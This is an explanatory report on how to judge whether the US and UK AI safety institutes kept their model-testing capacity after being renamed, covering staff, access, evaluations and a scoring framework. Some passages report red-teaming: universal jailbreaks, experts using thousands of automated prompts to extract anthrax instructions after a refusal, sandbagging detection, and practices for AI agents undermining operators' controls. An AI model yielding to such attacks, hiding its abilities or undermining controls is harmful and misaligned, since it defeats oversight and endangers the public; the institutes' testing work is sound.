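# How to judge whether the US and UK AI safety institutes kept their capacity after being renamed

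## The two institutes and their changes of name

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a government body called the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models. Their staff obtain models from the companies that built them, test what the models can do and how easily users can get around their protections, and report the results to the company and their own government. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The name changes don't show whether either institute lost any of its ability to test models, which is harder to determine.

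### What the institutes do

The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models keep improving, so an institute that doesn't update its methods falls behind. For example, tests that challenged the best model of late 2024 may reveal little about the best model of late 2026.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a typical evaluation. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the US centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts assembled the questions, and Scale tested about 30 frontier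 models on them. The models answered about half correctly, and the best model about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The scores concern capability and the willingness to answer concerns safeguards, and a government would want to know about both. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill.

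A test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the UK institute's director, reports that the institute's staff attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic models and found dozens of vulnerabilities. These included new universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a model's refusals across many kinds of request). Beaumont counts these vulnerabilities among the flaws that the institute helped developers fix. He says his staff also briefed national security officials and ran exercises with them. This is a director's account of his own organisation, but it shows that the work has two audiences, developers and national security officials.

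All of this depends on the developers' consent. A company keeps an unreleased model on its own computers, and neither institute has the legal power to demand it. They rely instead on access agreements, under which a developer voluntarily lets a government institute test its models. Beaumont mentions memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all with commitments to work with the institute. The American centre's task list also provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers. A company can therefore delay, narrow or end access, which would leave even an institute with excellent staff much less to test.

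The US centre doesn't need a developer's permission to evaluate an open-weight model, because the developer has published the model's parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre within the Commerce Department, lists one such evaluation, of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. The centre could keep publishing regular reports on Chinese models even if every American developer denied it access.

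### The dates

| Date | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The government launches the AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department sets up the US AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | The government renames it the AI Security Institute | |
| 3 June 2025 | | The Commerce Secretary announces its conversion into CAISI |
| 29 September 2026 | | President Trump orders federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" |
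| By 16 October 2026 | | NIST is using the name CAISSI |

### From safety to security in Britain

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The evaluations were to cover dangerous uses, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of human control over them.

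Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the new name in February 2025. The institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Officially, it would continue its evaluations and research. The government added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the exclusion of bias. Kyle's assurance is consistent with that exclusion only if bias was already a small part of the institute's work.

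Ten months later Beaumont wrote of "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The work he lists is wider than the word "security" suggests. It includes an experiment on AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, a test for early signs of self-replication, and methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. Some of this work may have begun under the old name, since research takes time to publish. But in late 2025, after the renaming, the institute launched a partnership with Google DeepMind whose subjects include AI's impact on economic activity and "socio-affective alignment", roughly how AI systems affect the people who form relationships with them. The narrower mission therefore did not confine the institute to weapons and crime, though Beaumont's list does not show how much of its effort went to each subject.

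### From safety to standards in the United States

The American institute came out of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Its May 2024 strategy set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practice, and to support the institutions and coordination needed for safety. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* summarises the institute's original purpose as standards for transparency, robustness and reliability, and a consortium on responsible development. Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, but the institute continued to exist.

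In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was about to choose a name that kept the word "safety". A source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Within a week the administration had dropped "safety" from the name, so it had apparently decided much of the institute's role before deciding what to call it.

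At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the purpose as providing a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His formal statement on 3 June was harsher. He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The institute had never had the power to impose binding standards, so his statement expressed an attitude more than a change in its powers. The centre stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed in its slides on the change.

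FedScoop judged the primary role "more or less the same" after the change, while Investing News Network saw "a sharp ideological divergence". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the change and referred to "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because FedScoop was considering the staff's daily work and Investing News Network was considering whose interests that work would serve.

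The official task lists support both readings. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the first items of the June 2025 list, ETCentric reproduced the last ones, and Investing News Network summarised those in between. The current list is on the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Task | US AI Safety Institute, to 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
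|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and voluntary standards | For safety | For security | For security |
| Voluntary agreements with developers; model evaluations | Yes | Yes, for risks to national security | As in 2025 |
| Joint work with other federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency and reliability of models | Among its aims | Not named | Not named |
| Rival countries' systems: capability, adoption, hidden backdoors | Not among its stated goals | Added | As in 2025 |
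| Work abroad | Cooperation on AI safety | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards | As in 2025 |

The June 2025 change kept the core of the centre's testing work and added tasks concerning competition with other countries. The centre's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of human control over AI systems is not among these examples, but the wording "such as" allows for it, and the centre has since done work on it that is not in its task list. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls.

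### From AI to "super intelligence"

The second American renaming had a different origin, an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. An executive order is a presidential instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress and cannot amend a statute. The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which carries that date and is listed among the executive orders. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that he signed it that day. Mondaq's legal commentary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, gives the order's number as 14434.

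Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text of the order. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They need not alter older regulations, contracts or historical documents. Section 3 gives the new term the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, including an email spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, which ended on 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. The legal scope of the term will not change until Congress enacts one.

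The order does not mention NIST or its centre. NIST renamed the centre to comply with a rule for the whole executive branch, and Mondaq quotes a notice on NIST's website that it was updating its communications "as directed". The exact date of the centre's change is unclear, but NIST was using the name CAISSI by Friday 16 October, when it announced the incident practices, so the change came within seventeen days of the order's signing. Other bodies changed their names at the same time, including the NSA's partner in the incident practices, its "Super Intelligence Security Center", and NIST's outside consortium, which became the SI Consortium. None of this suggests that anyone had singled out the centre.

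The actual title puts innovation ahead of standards and adds "Advancing", whereas simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The task list shows no such reordering. Apart from "SI" for "AI", its visible differences from June 2025 are clerical: "NIST staff" replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and two items on international work are now one.

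MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's explanation from the morning of the signing: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial". The White House argued in its fact sheet that the new name conveys what the technology can truly do. Critics objected that the official usage invites confusion, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) added that a new word does not ease public worries about AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* called the shift "linguistic rather than architectural". The Force in that title is a temporary White House task force, separate from the centre despite the similar name.

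The change makes it easy to miscount the centre's output. Agencies may leave old documents unchanged, so NIST's news pages still list the evaluations of early 2026 under CAISI, while *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a NIST draft on measuring how far AI helps its users, came out in November under CAISSI. A search on the newest name alone makes the centre appear to have begun in October 2026, and a search on the older names makes it appear to have closed then. The Scale AI partnership behind DualChem began in February 2025, under the original institute, and continued through both renamings.

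### What the names leave open

The American centre's task list hardly changed between June 2025 and November 2026, but its circumstances did. Trump signed another order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). By autumn, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped releasing its regular safety assessments. The British government narrowed its institute's stated mission, while the institute's director reported a larger team and more models tested than ever. An institute can grow, stagnate or lose capacity after a change of name, and it can do so while its mission statement stays the same. Judging which has happened requires evidence about who works at each institute, what they can spend, which models they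 obtain and when, and whether anyone acts on their findings.

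## Defining capacity and setting the test in advance

People can reach opposite verdicts on the same institute by choosing different facts. A minister can cite a larger budget while a critic cites a model that a developer withheld from the institute, and both facts may be correct. An assessor should therefore decide what capacity means, and what would count as losing it, before looking at the evidence.

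Capacity here means the ability to obtain an advanced model, test it competently, and get the result to someone who can act on it. It does not depend on which risks a government wants its institute to study. In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly defines the quality of governance by how well officials carry out their tasks, whatever goals their political leaders set. By this standard, Britain changed its institute's goals when it excluded bias from the institute's work. The exclusion would reduce capacity only if the institute also lost people or skills it needs for its remaining work.

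### Inputs, outputs and effects

An institute's inputs are its staff, money, computing power and access to models. Its outputs are its evaluations. Its effects are the decisions those evaluations change, such as a developer's decision to repair a safeguard or delay a release. Inputs are usually the easiest to count and effects the hardest, so people may mistake a bigger budget for proof of more influence.

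Inputs can grow without producing the intended work. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a 1996 survey in rural India that found 48% of teachers absent. The government then paid for more teachers, training and buildings. When the surveyors returned in 2008, enrolment had risen and many buildings had improved, but their preliminary figure for absence was still 48%. In the Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse that judges used twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited.

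Outputs can also exist without visible effects. Both AI institutes tested a version of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the tests in o1's system card, the document that reports a model's risks and safeguards, but left out the results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges a similar joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet but names no resulting change. The companies may have made changes privately, but these acknowledgements show only that the tests took place.

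A decision can also change for reasons unrelated to an institute. A developer that delays a model after a government test may have found the same fault itself, or the model may not have been ready. The change counts as the institute's effect only if evidence connects the decision to the institute's finding.

### Form without function

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, stated goals and policies) from what its people do each day. They argue that many organisations adopt a structure because outsiders consider it proper, and that this brings them money and trust whether or not it helps the work. When the structure and the work conflict, managers let the two diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Their example is hospitals, which treat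 patients but try to ignore data on how many they cure.

Meyer and Rowan place schools, research units and government bureaucracies among the organisations most prone to this, because outsiders find their output hard to judge. Model evaluations are at least as hard to judge, because few people outside the developers and the institutes can tell a thorough test from a shallow one.

The same theory suggests that a new name could protect capacity. Meyer and Rowan observe that the right label can make an activity look valuable and win it support. An institute named for security or innovation may keep its funding under a government that distrusts the word "safety", and its staff may continue much the same work. Meyer and Rowan also don't assume that decoupling is harmful overall, and they allow that people acting in good faith behind a ceremonial front may serve an organisation's long-term purpose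 well.

Pritchett and colleagues are less forgiving in their 2012 paper, where they use "isomorphic mimicry" to mean copying the outward form of a successful organisation without its function. In a later chapter, *Looking like a state*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock say that "looks like" then substitutes for "does". In the 2012 paper, Pritchett and colleagues partly blame funders, who find it convenient to count money spent and training sessions held. They also describe "premature load bearing", in which a new organisation is given tasks far beyond its strength and fails at them while appearing to reform. A long list of official duties could do this to a small testing centre.

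That research covered poor countries that borrowed designs from rich ones, whereas the two AI institutes were among the first of their kind and had little to copy. But a weakened institute could imitate its own past by keeping its website, task list and report style after the specialists who did the work behind them had left.

Scholars disagree about what to measure instead. Pritchett and colleagues see promise in aid schemes that pay only after a third party has verified a result. Fukuyama rejects final results as a measure of the state. He argues that literacy and health depend on society as well as on government, and cites the Coleman Report, an American study of the 1960s, which found that family and friends affected pupils' results much more than public spending on schools did. He adds that services are hard to measure, and that a police force may cut crime by torturing suspects. He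 would measure resources, officials' professional skill, and their freedom from detailed political instructions, which he calls autonomy. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes two camps and places Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman in the one that favors measuring results. Holt and Manning (2014) side with Fukuyama in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*.

Fukuyama's "outputs" are mostly what this report calls effects. His objection is strongest against effects and weaker against evaluations, which are the institute's own work. Whether a developer delays a model depends on its competitors, its investors and its own tests as well as on the institute. A decision traceable to the institute is therefore strong evidence of capacity, but the lack of one does not prove failure, because the definition of capacity requires only that the result reach someone who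 can act.

Fukuyama also separates what a state does from what it could do. The United States raised far more tax during the world wars than in peacetime, so its low peacetime taxes were a choice. Similarly, an institute that stops publishing may still be testing models in secret. Its silence is a reason to check its staff, money and access, but does not by itself show that it has lost capacity.

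### The baseline

November and December 2024 are the best starting point for comparing the two institutes, because both were then testing the same models before release. They first shared results from such a test on 19 November, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier, on 22 October, according to the US institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The US institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the second joint test, of a model that OpenAI released on 5 December.

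MLex notes that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude, so each did its own testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* describes memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for the US institute's access to major new models before and after release.

The joint reports also set a standard of detail. The Claude report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is at least 46 pages long and includes the instructions US AISI gave an automated grader when testing the model's safeguards. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) has a section on the limits of its results. A later report that gave only scores would fall short of this standard, even though it would increase the number of evaluations.

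If each comparison started just before the renaming, the British one would start in February 2025 and the American one in June. The American comparison would then miss any capacity the institute had already lost since Trump took office in January.

The chosen months also have drawbacks. Two months is too short a period to establish a yearly rate of testing, since the two joint reports partly reflect when Anthropic and OpenAI happened to release models. The British institute was also young and growing. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* put its technical team at more than 30 researchers before the Seoul summit of May 2024, so staying at its December 2024 size would be a modest achievement. And even then, the companies' documents showed little effect from the tests, so it would be unfair to treat a similar lack of evidence in 2026 as a decline.

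### The pace of AI

An institute could be the same in every respect as it was in 2024 and still be less useful, because the models it tests have changed. Some tests were already too easy in the baseline period. In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. According to US AISI, the participants acknowledged that the benchmarks, especially those for school mathematics and reading comprehension, were "likely saturated", meaning that models already scored too close to the top for the results to be very informative. They went ahead in order to practise joint testing.

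Testing each model properly also takes more work than it used to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its steps. Evaluators must try many arrangements to find the model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check that a success or failure was genuine. The same staff may therefore test fewer models each year. The number of models tested can also hide a fall in coverage. For example, if an institute tested two of the four important models released in one year and two of the ten released in a later year, its output would be steady but its coverage would fall from 50% to 20%.

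Budgets can also fall behind AI capabilities. The White House prepared its 2027 request for the US centre before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP considers significantly better at carrying out large cyberattacks autonomously. IFP estimates that a "limited" centre would need $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million, could do everything in the administration's plans for it, including broader and more frequent tests. IFP wants the centre to have more money, and its estimates rest partly on interviews with staff at evaluation organisations, so the figures are better used as a rough guide than as a pass mark. IFP did not estimate the budget for a British equivalent.

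The comparisons with 2024 and with current models need separate verdicts. The first shows whether an institute lost capacity after its renaming. The second shows whether it has enough capacity for the models of 2026, and an institute could have too little even if it had lost none.

### What would count as kept, reduced or lost

The thresholds below refer to the baseline. "Leading developers" are the companies that make frontier models.

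| Measure | Kept | Reduced | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | At least 90% of the baseline number, with a specialist in each main subject | Between 50% and 90%, or a main subject without a specialist | Below 50%, or too few people to run a full test |
| Money and compute | At least 90% of baseline spending after inflation, and enough compute for full tests | Between 50% and 90%, or too little compute for some tests | Below 50%, or no means to test a new frontier model |
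| Access | At least two leading developers supply models before release, with time to test them | Only one does, or models arrive too late for full tests | None does |
| Evaluations | New frontier models tested on the baseline subjects, in checkable detail | Fewer subjects, outdated tests or bare scores | No test of a new frontier model for a year |
| Influence | Developers and officials receive results in time to act | Results come after release, or reach only developers or only officials | Nobody able to act receives them |
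| Control | The institute's scientists choose their methods and can report unwelcome results | Another body chooses the methods or holds back findings | Another body makes the findings, and the institute supplies only staff or a name |

The 90% and 50% lines are conventions. The first is below 100% because ordinary turnover can move a small team's headcount by several per cent. The second is at 50% because a team that has lost half its specialists will probably struggle to cover the same subjects. Readers can use other lines if they choose them before seeing the results. The right entry for missing evidence is "unknown".

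The staff row counts technical staff because an institute could replace its chemists with press officers without changing its total headcount. The influence row does not require a publicly credited fix because the baseline documents contained none. Such a fix would be stronger evidence that the results are reaching developers and would suggest an improvement on 2024.

The control row allows for ordinary political direction. Fukuyama argues that bureaucracies do badly at both extremes of control, because officials bound by too many detailed rules cannot use their judgement, while those free of all control may set national policy themselves, as the German and Japanese armed forces did before the world wars. He thinks skilled staff should have more freedom than unskilled staff. A minister can set an institute a broad goal, such as concentrating on cyberattacks, but takes over its scientists'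 work by telling them what to find.

Control also matters when one official has too many roles. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security lets the director of the National Security Agency set the standards for identifying the most cyber-capable models and decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A testing institute can provide that check only if it is free to disagree with the director.

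### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A fact about these measures helps to distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Even a weak institute could probably get a developer to sign an agreement, because signing requires little of the developer, so the announcement of an agreement is weak evidence of capacity.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change the odds that capacity survived. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if capacity survived, divided by the probability of seeing it if capacity did not survive. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

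| Evidence | Probability if capacity survived | Probability if it did not | Odds if the evidence appears | Odds if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signing announcement | 0.9 | 0.7 | Multiply by about 1.3 | Divide by 3 |
| A developer credits the institute with a specific fix | 0.6 | 0.1 | Multiply by 6 | Divide by 2.25 |

If the probability that capacity survived starts at 50%, the announcement raises it to about 56% and the credited fix raises it to about 86%. The absence of an announcement lowers it to 25% (last column), because announcements are so common whether or not capacity survived. The absence of a credited fix lowers it only to about 31%, since even a strong institute often gets no public credit.

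Nobody has measured these probabilities, and two institutes are far too few to estimate them, so the calculation is useful mainly for ranking evidence. Evidence that would be hard to produce for an institute that had lost its capacity, such as a detailed report on an unreleased model, deserves more weight than evidence it could produce easily.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if each new piece of evidence is independent of the earlier ones, whether we assume that capacity survived or that it did not. Suppose a developer credits the institute with a fix, the institute issues a press release about it, and a newspaper reports the press release. Treating these as three independent facts would multiply the odds by 6 three times, or by 216 in total, and turn an even chance into near certainty. But all three describe the same fix, and once the developer has credited the institute, the press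 release and the article would probably follow whether or not the institute's wider capacity had survived, so they should barely move the odds.

Other links are less obvious. A developer that credits a fix has almost certainly signed an agreement already, so the signing adds little evidence once the fix is known. A larger budget pays for more staff, so counting both as good news counts some of the same money twice. In such cases the assessor should ask how likely the second fact was, given the first, under each explanation. If it was about equally likely under both, it adds no evidence.

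### Combining the measures

Taking a weighted average of the scores for each measure, though the simplest way to reach an overall verdict, can hide the lack of something an institute cannot work without. Suppose an institute scores 10 out of 10 for staff, 9 for money, 9 for its links with decision-makers, and 0 for access because no developer will give it a model and it can find none elsewhere. Its average is a healthy-looking 7, or 5.6 if access counts double, but it cannot test anything. Fukuyama has a related worry about measuring whole countries. He thinks single aggregate scores can mislead and that neither capacity nor autonomy is an adequate measure alone.

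The alternative is a rule that no strength offsets a missing essential. Under this rule the imaginary institute has lost its capacity, however good its staff. But one poorly measured item can decide the verdict. If a brief dispute with a developer interrupted an institute's access, the institute could be judged to have lost its capacity even though access would resume a month later. The rule also gives the same verdict to an institute that barely meets every requirement and to one that has doubled in size.

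The essentials rule is still the better choice, because its errors are easier to correct. An assessor can wait to see whether an interruption lasts, and can report growth alongside the verdict, but nobody can tell from an average of 7 that the institute has no access to models. The three essentials follow from the definition of capacity and are access to models, competent evaluations, and delivery of results to people who can act. The overall verdict is the worst of the three results, and "lost" requires positive evidence that the failure has continued for at least six months.

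Problems with staff, money or control are early warnings. They do not count directly towards the verdict, because their effects should appear in the three essentials. For example, an institute whose senior testers have just resigned may still be publishing work they finished before leaving, so "kept, but at risk" would be a fair description. If one essential is unknown and the other two are sound, the verdict is "not established".

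If no developer gives an institute access to models before release, the institute can no longer warn about closed models before the public can use them, and the verdict for that work should be "lost". The institute can still test open-weight models, and that capacity needs a separate verdict, reached by the same rule.

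## Counting technical staff and tracking leadership

A headcount can give early warning that an institute's testing will suffer, but only if the assessor counts the same kinds of staff on each date. The British government publishes a rough figure for its institute. The American government doesn't appear to publish one for its centre, so the best US estimate depends on one news site's comparison with Britain.

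### Whom to count

Technical staff are people who design, run or interpret model tests or do related research. At the UK institute they include the engineers who maintain Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and the researchers who study how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Policy, communications and administrative staff don't count. Neither do outside researchers funded by the institute's grants, because the institute can't reassign them to test a new model.

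Managers are harder to classify. Nate Burnikell led the UK institute's research and evaluation teams before he became its chief strategy officer in August 2026. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists earlier work on the government's covid taskforce and on a scheme to support displaced Ukrainians. An assessor could count him as technical staff in his old job because he set research strategy, or leave him out because other people designed the tests. Either choice is reasonable, but switching between them from one year to the next would create a false gain or loss.

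Part-time work causes a similar problem. In August 2025 Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. A headcount includes her as one person before and after the appointment. A count of full-time equivalents would show any drop in her hours at the institute, because someone who works there half the week counts as 0.5.

### Where the figures come from

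Departmental accounts are a good place to start because a senior official answers to Parliament for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the UK institute, reports in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff" (DSIT, 2026). The figure comes from the permanent secretary's introductory statement, which doesn't give the date of the count, so it could be from the end of March or from mid-July, when the department published the accounts.

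A parliamentary answer could give a more exact count, because a member of Parliament can ask a minister how many full-time-equivalent staff were in post on a given day, by profession and type of contract. Members of Congress can ask the Commerce Department the same question. The wording matters, since a minister asked only about "staff" can give a total that includes the press office.

NIST has web pages for individual employees. One of them, *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), lists her as a research scientist on the centre's Applied Systems team, and the label "(Fed)" after her name presumably marks her as a federal employee. NIST created the page on 16 June 2026, but she may have started work earlier. Counting these pages gives at best a minimum number of staff, because some staff may not have a page and NIST may be slow to remove people who leave. Searches of professional networking sites also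 miss people, and would probably miss more at an institute that recruits from the intelligence agencies. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* notes that people who have worked in intelligence often have little online presence.

A job advertisement shows that an institute wants to hire, but the post may stay empty. An invitation to express interest is even weaker evidence of new staff. In March 2026, the US centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there as it expanded (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). NIST warns in an advertisement for a research scientist that its expression-of-interest form is not an application.

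Press reports often mix up technical staff and total staff. Satariano and Mozur put the total staff of the UK's AI Security Institute at about 100 in *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of a New York Times article from May 2026. A month later, the institute claimed on its website to have more than 100 technical staff, and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The newspaper had probably reported the number of technical staff as the total.

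An institute's own staff count can be badly out of date. In early 2026, one of the AI Security Institute's web pages still listed "over 30 technical staff" above news items from that February. The number matches the institute's May 2024 progress report, so a reader relying on the page would have concluded that the team had not grown in 21 months.

Once a figure has a date, the assessor should separate permanent employees from secondees (people on loan from another employer), contractors and vacancies. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to allow transfers of experts, and their governments recommitted to exchanging staff in September 2025. If a British tester spent a year at the US centre on a British salary, both bodies could include that person in their totals. Contractors can run tests as well as employees can, but may take their knowledge with them when their contracts end. Vacancies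 should be listed separately, even if the institute expects to fill them.

### The count from 2024 to 2026

| Date | UK institute | US centre | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October 2023 | Unknown | Official; recruits, not a total |
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers | Unknown | Official |
| November and December 2024 (baseline) | Unknown, probably above 30 | Unknown | Estimate |
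| 2025 | Unknown | Director resigned; other departures unknown | Press |
| May 2026 | About 100 employees in all | Unknown | Press; probably too low |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Unknown | Official |
| July 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK institute's staff, so under 50 people if the UK total was 150 | UK official; US estimate |
| October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Unknown | Official |
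| December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | |

The UK institute has very probably kept its numbers, though its exact size in December 2024 is missing. Its 100 technical staff would be less than 90% of the baseline only if it had more than 111 in December 2024. For that to be true, the team must have more than tripled in the seven months after May 2024 and then shrunk, but the official sources describe growth throughout.

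The recent British figures are less informative about 2026. In October the AI Security Institute still claimed "over 100 technical staff", the same figure as in June. The team could have grown to 140 in between, or lost 20 people from a larger total, without making the claim false. The October figure may not reflect a new count, since the institute once left an old one on its website for a long time.

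The estimate for the US centre comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), which puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times the US centre's. The article doesn't specify whether this means technical staff or everyone. If it means everyone, the estimate depends on how many support staff the UK institute has. A UK total of 150 would put the US centre below 50 people, and a total of 200 would put it below 67. These are upper limits, so the centre could be much smaller.

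None of this establishes whether the US centre has shrunk. It may always have been far smaller than its British counterpart, and a team of 30 in 2026 would be a serious loss if it had 60 people in 2024 but growth if it had 20. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the US institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after Trump returned to office, but one resignation doesn't show how many other people left. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the staff who left in 2025, so the entry for US staff has to be "unknown".

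An assessor with time could measure some departures by using a web archive to list the people who had staff pages in December 2024, then checking how many were still at the centre two years later. This would miss anyone without a page, and the assessor would need to take care with people who had only moved to another part of NIST.

### What a total hides

An assessor should ask how many staff left as well as the net change in headcount, and ask for staff numbers by subject and seniority. Suppose a team of 100 loses 30 people in a year and hires 35. Its headcount rises to 105, but a third of its staff are now in their first year. If most of the senior chemists left, the institute may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would work.

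In June 2026 the UK institute's research areas included cyber misuse, safeguards, loss of control, and AI's influence on people's views. A specialist in persuasion experiments can't take over a cyber evaluation at short notice, so the institute could pass the 90% threshold and still lack a specialist in a main area. The public figures don't show how many people work in each area.

Some methods depend on very few people. Satariano and Mozur watched four of the UK institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The team, led by Xander Davies, also got hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. If four such people resigned from a technical staff of 100, the headcount would fall by only 4%, but the institute might lose much of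 its ability to test safeguards. Good documentation would reduce the loss, and the institute has published Inspect's code, so new staff could at least keep running the software. It would be harder to replace the testers' experience in choosing which attack to try next and judging when to distrust a result.

Recruitment rules affect who replaces staff who leave. Government pay scales generally can't match what frontier AI companies offer, so both institutes need people who will accept less money for other reasons. Davies took his post instead of a technology job in San Francisco, where the UK institute opened an office in 2024, partly to recruit. The US centre's advertised post is open only to American citizens, and reviewers read only the first two pages of an applicant's résumé. Britain, by contrast, could hire an American to run its attacks on safeguards. The US citizenship rule may be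 sensible for security work, but it makes a lost specialist harder to replace.

### A rough measure of workload

The number of models tested per technical staff member suggests how thinly an institute spreads its people. DSIT says the UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. With 100 technical staff, that is about one model for every three people.

Comparing the 30 models directly with the 100 people is misleading, because the models probably cover the institute's whole history while 100 is its size at the end. November 2023 to March 2026 is about 2.4 years, so 30 models would be roughly 12 a year. If the team grew steadily from 30 to 100 people over that time, it averaged 65. That is about 0.19 models per person per year, or one model a year for every five people.

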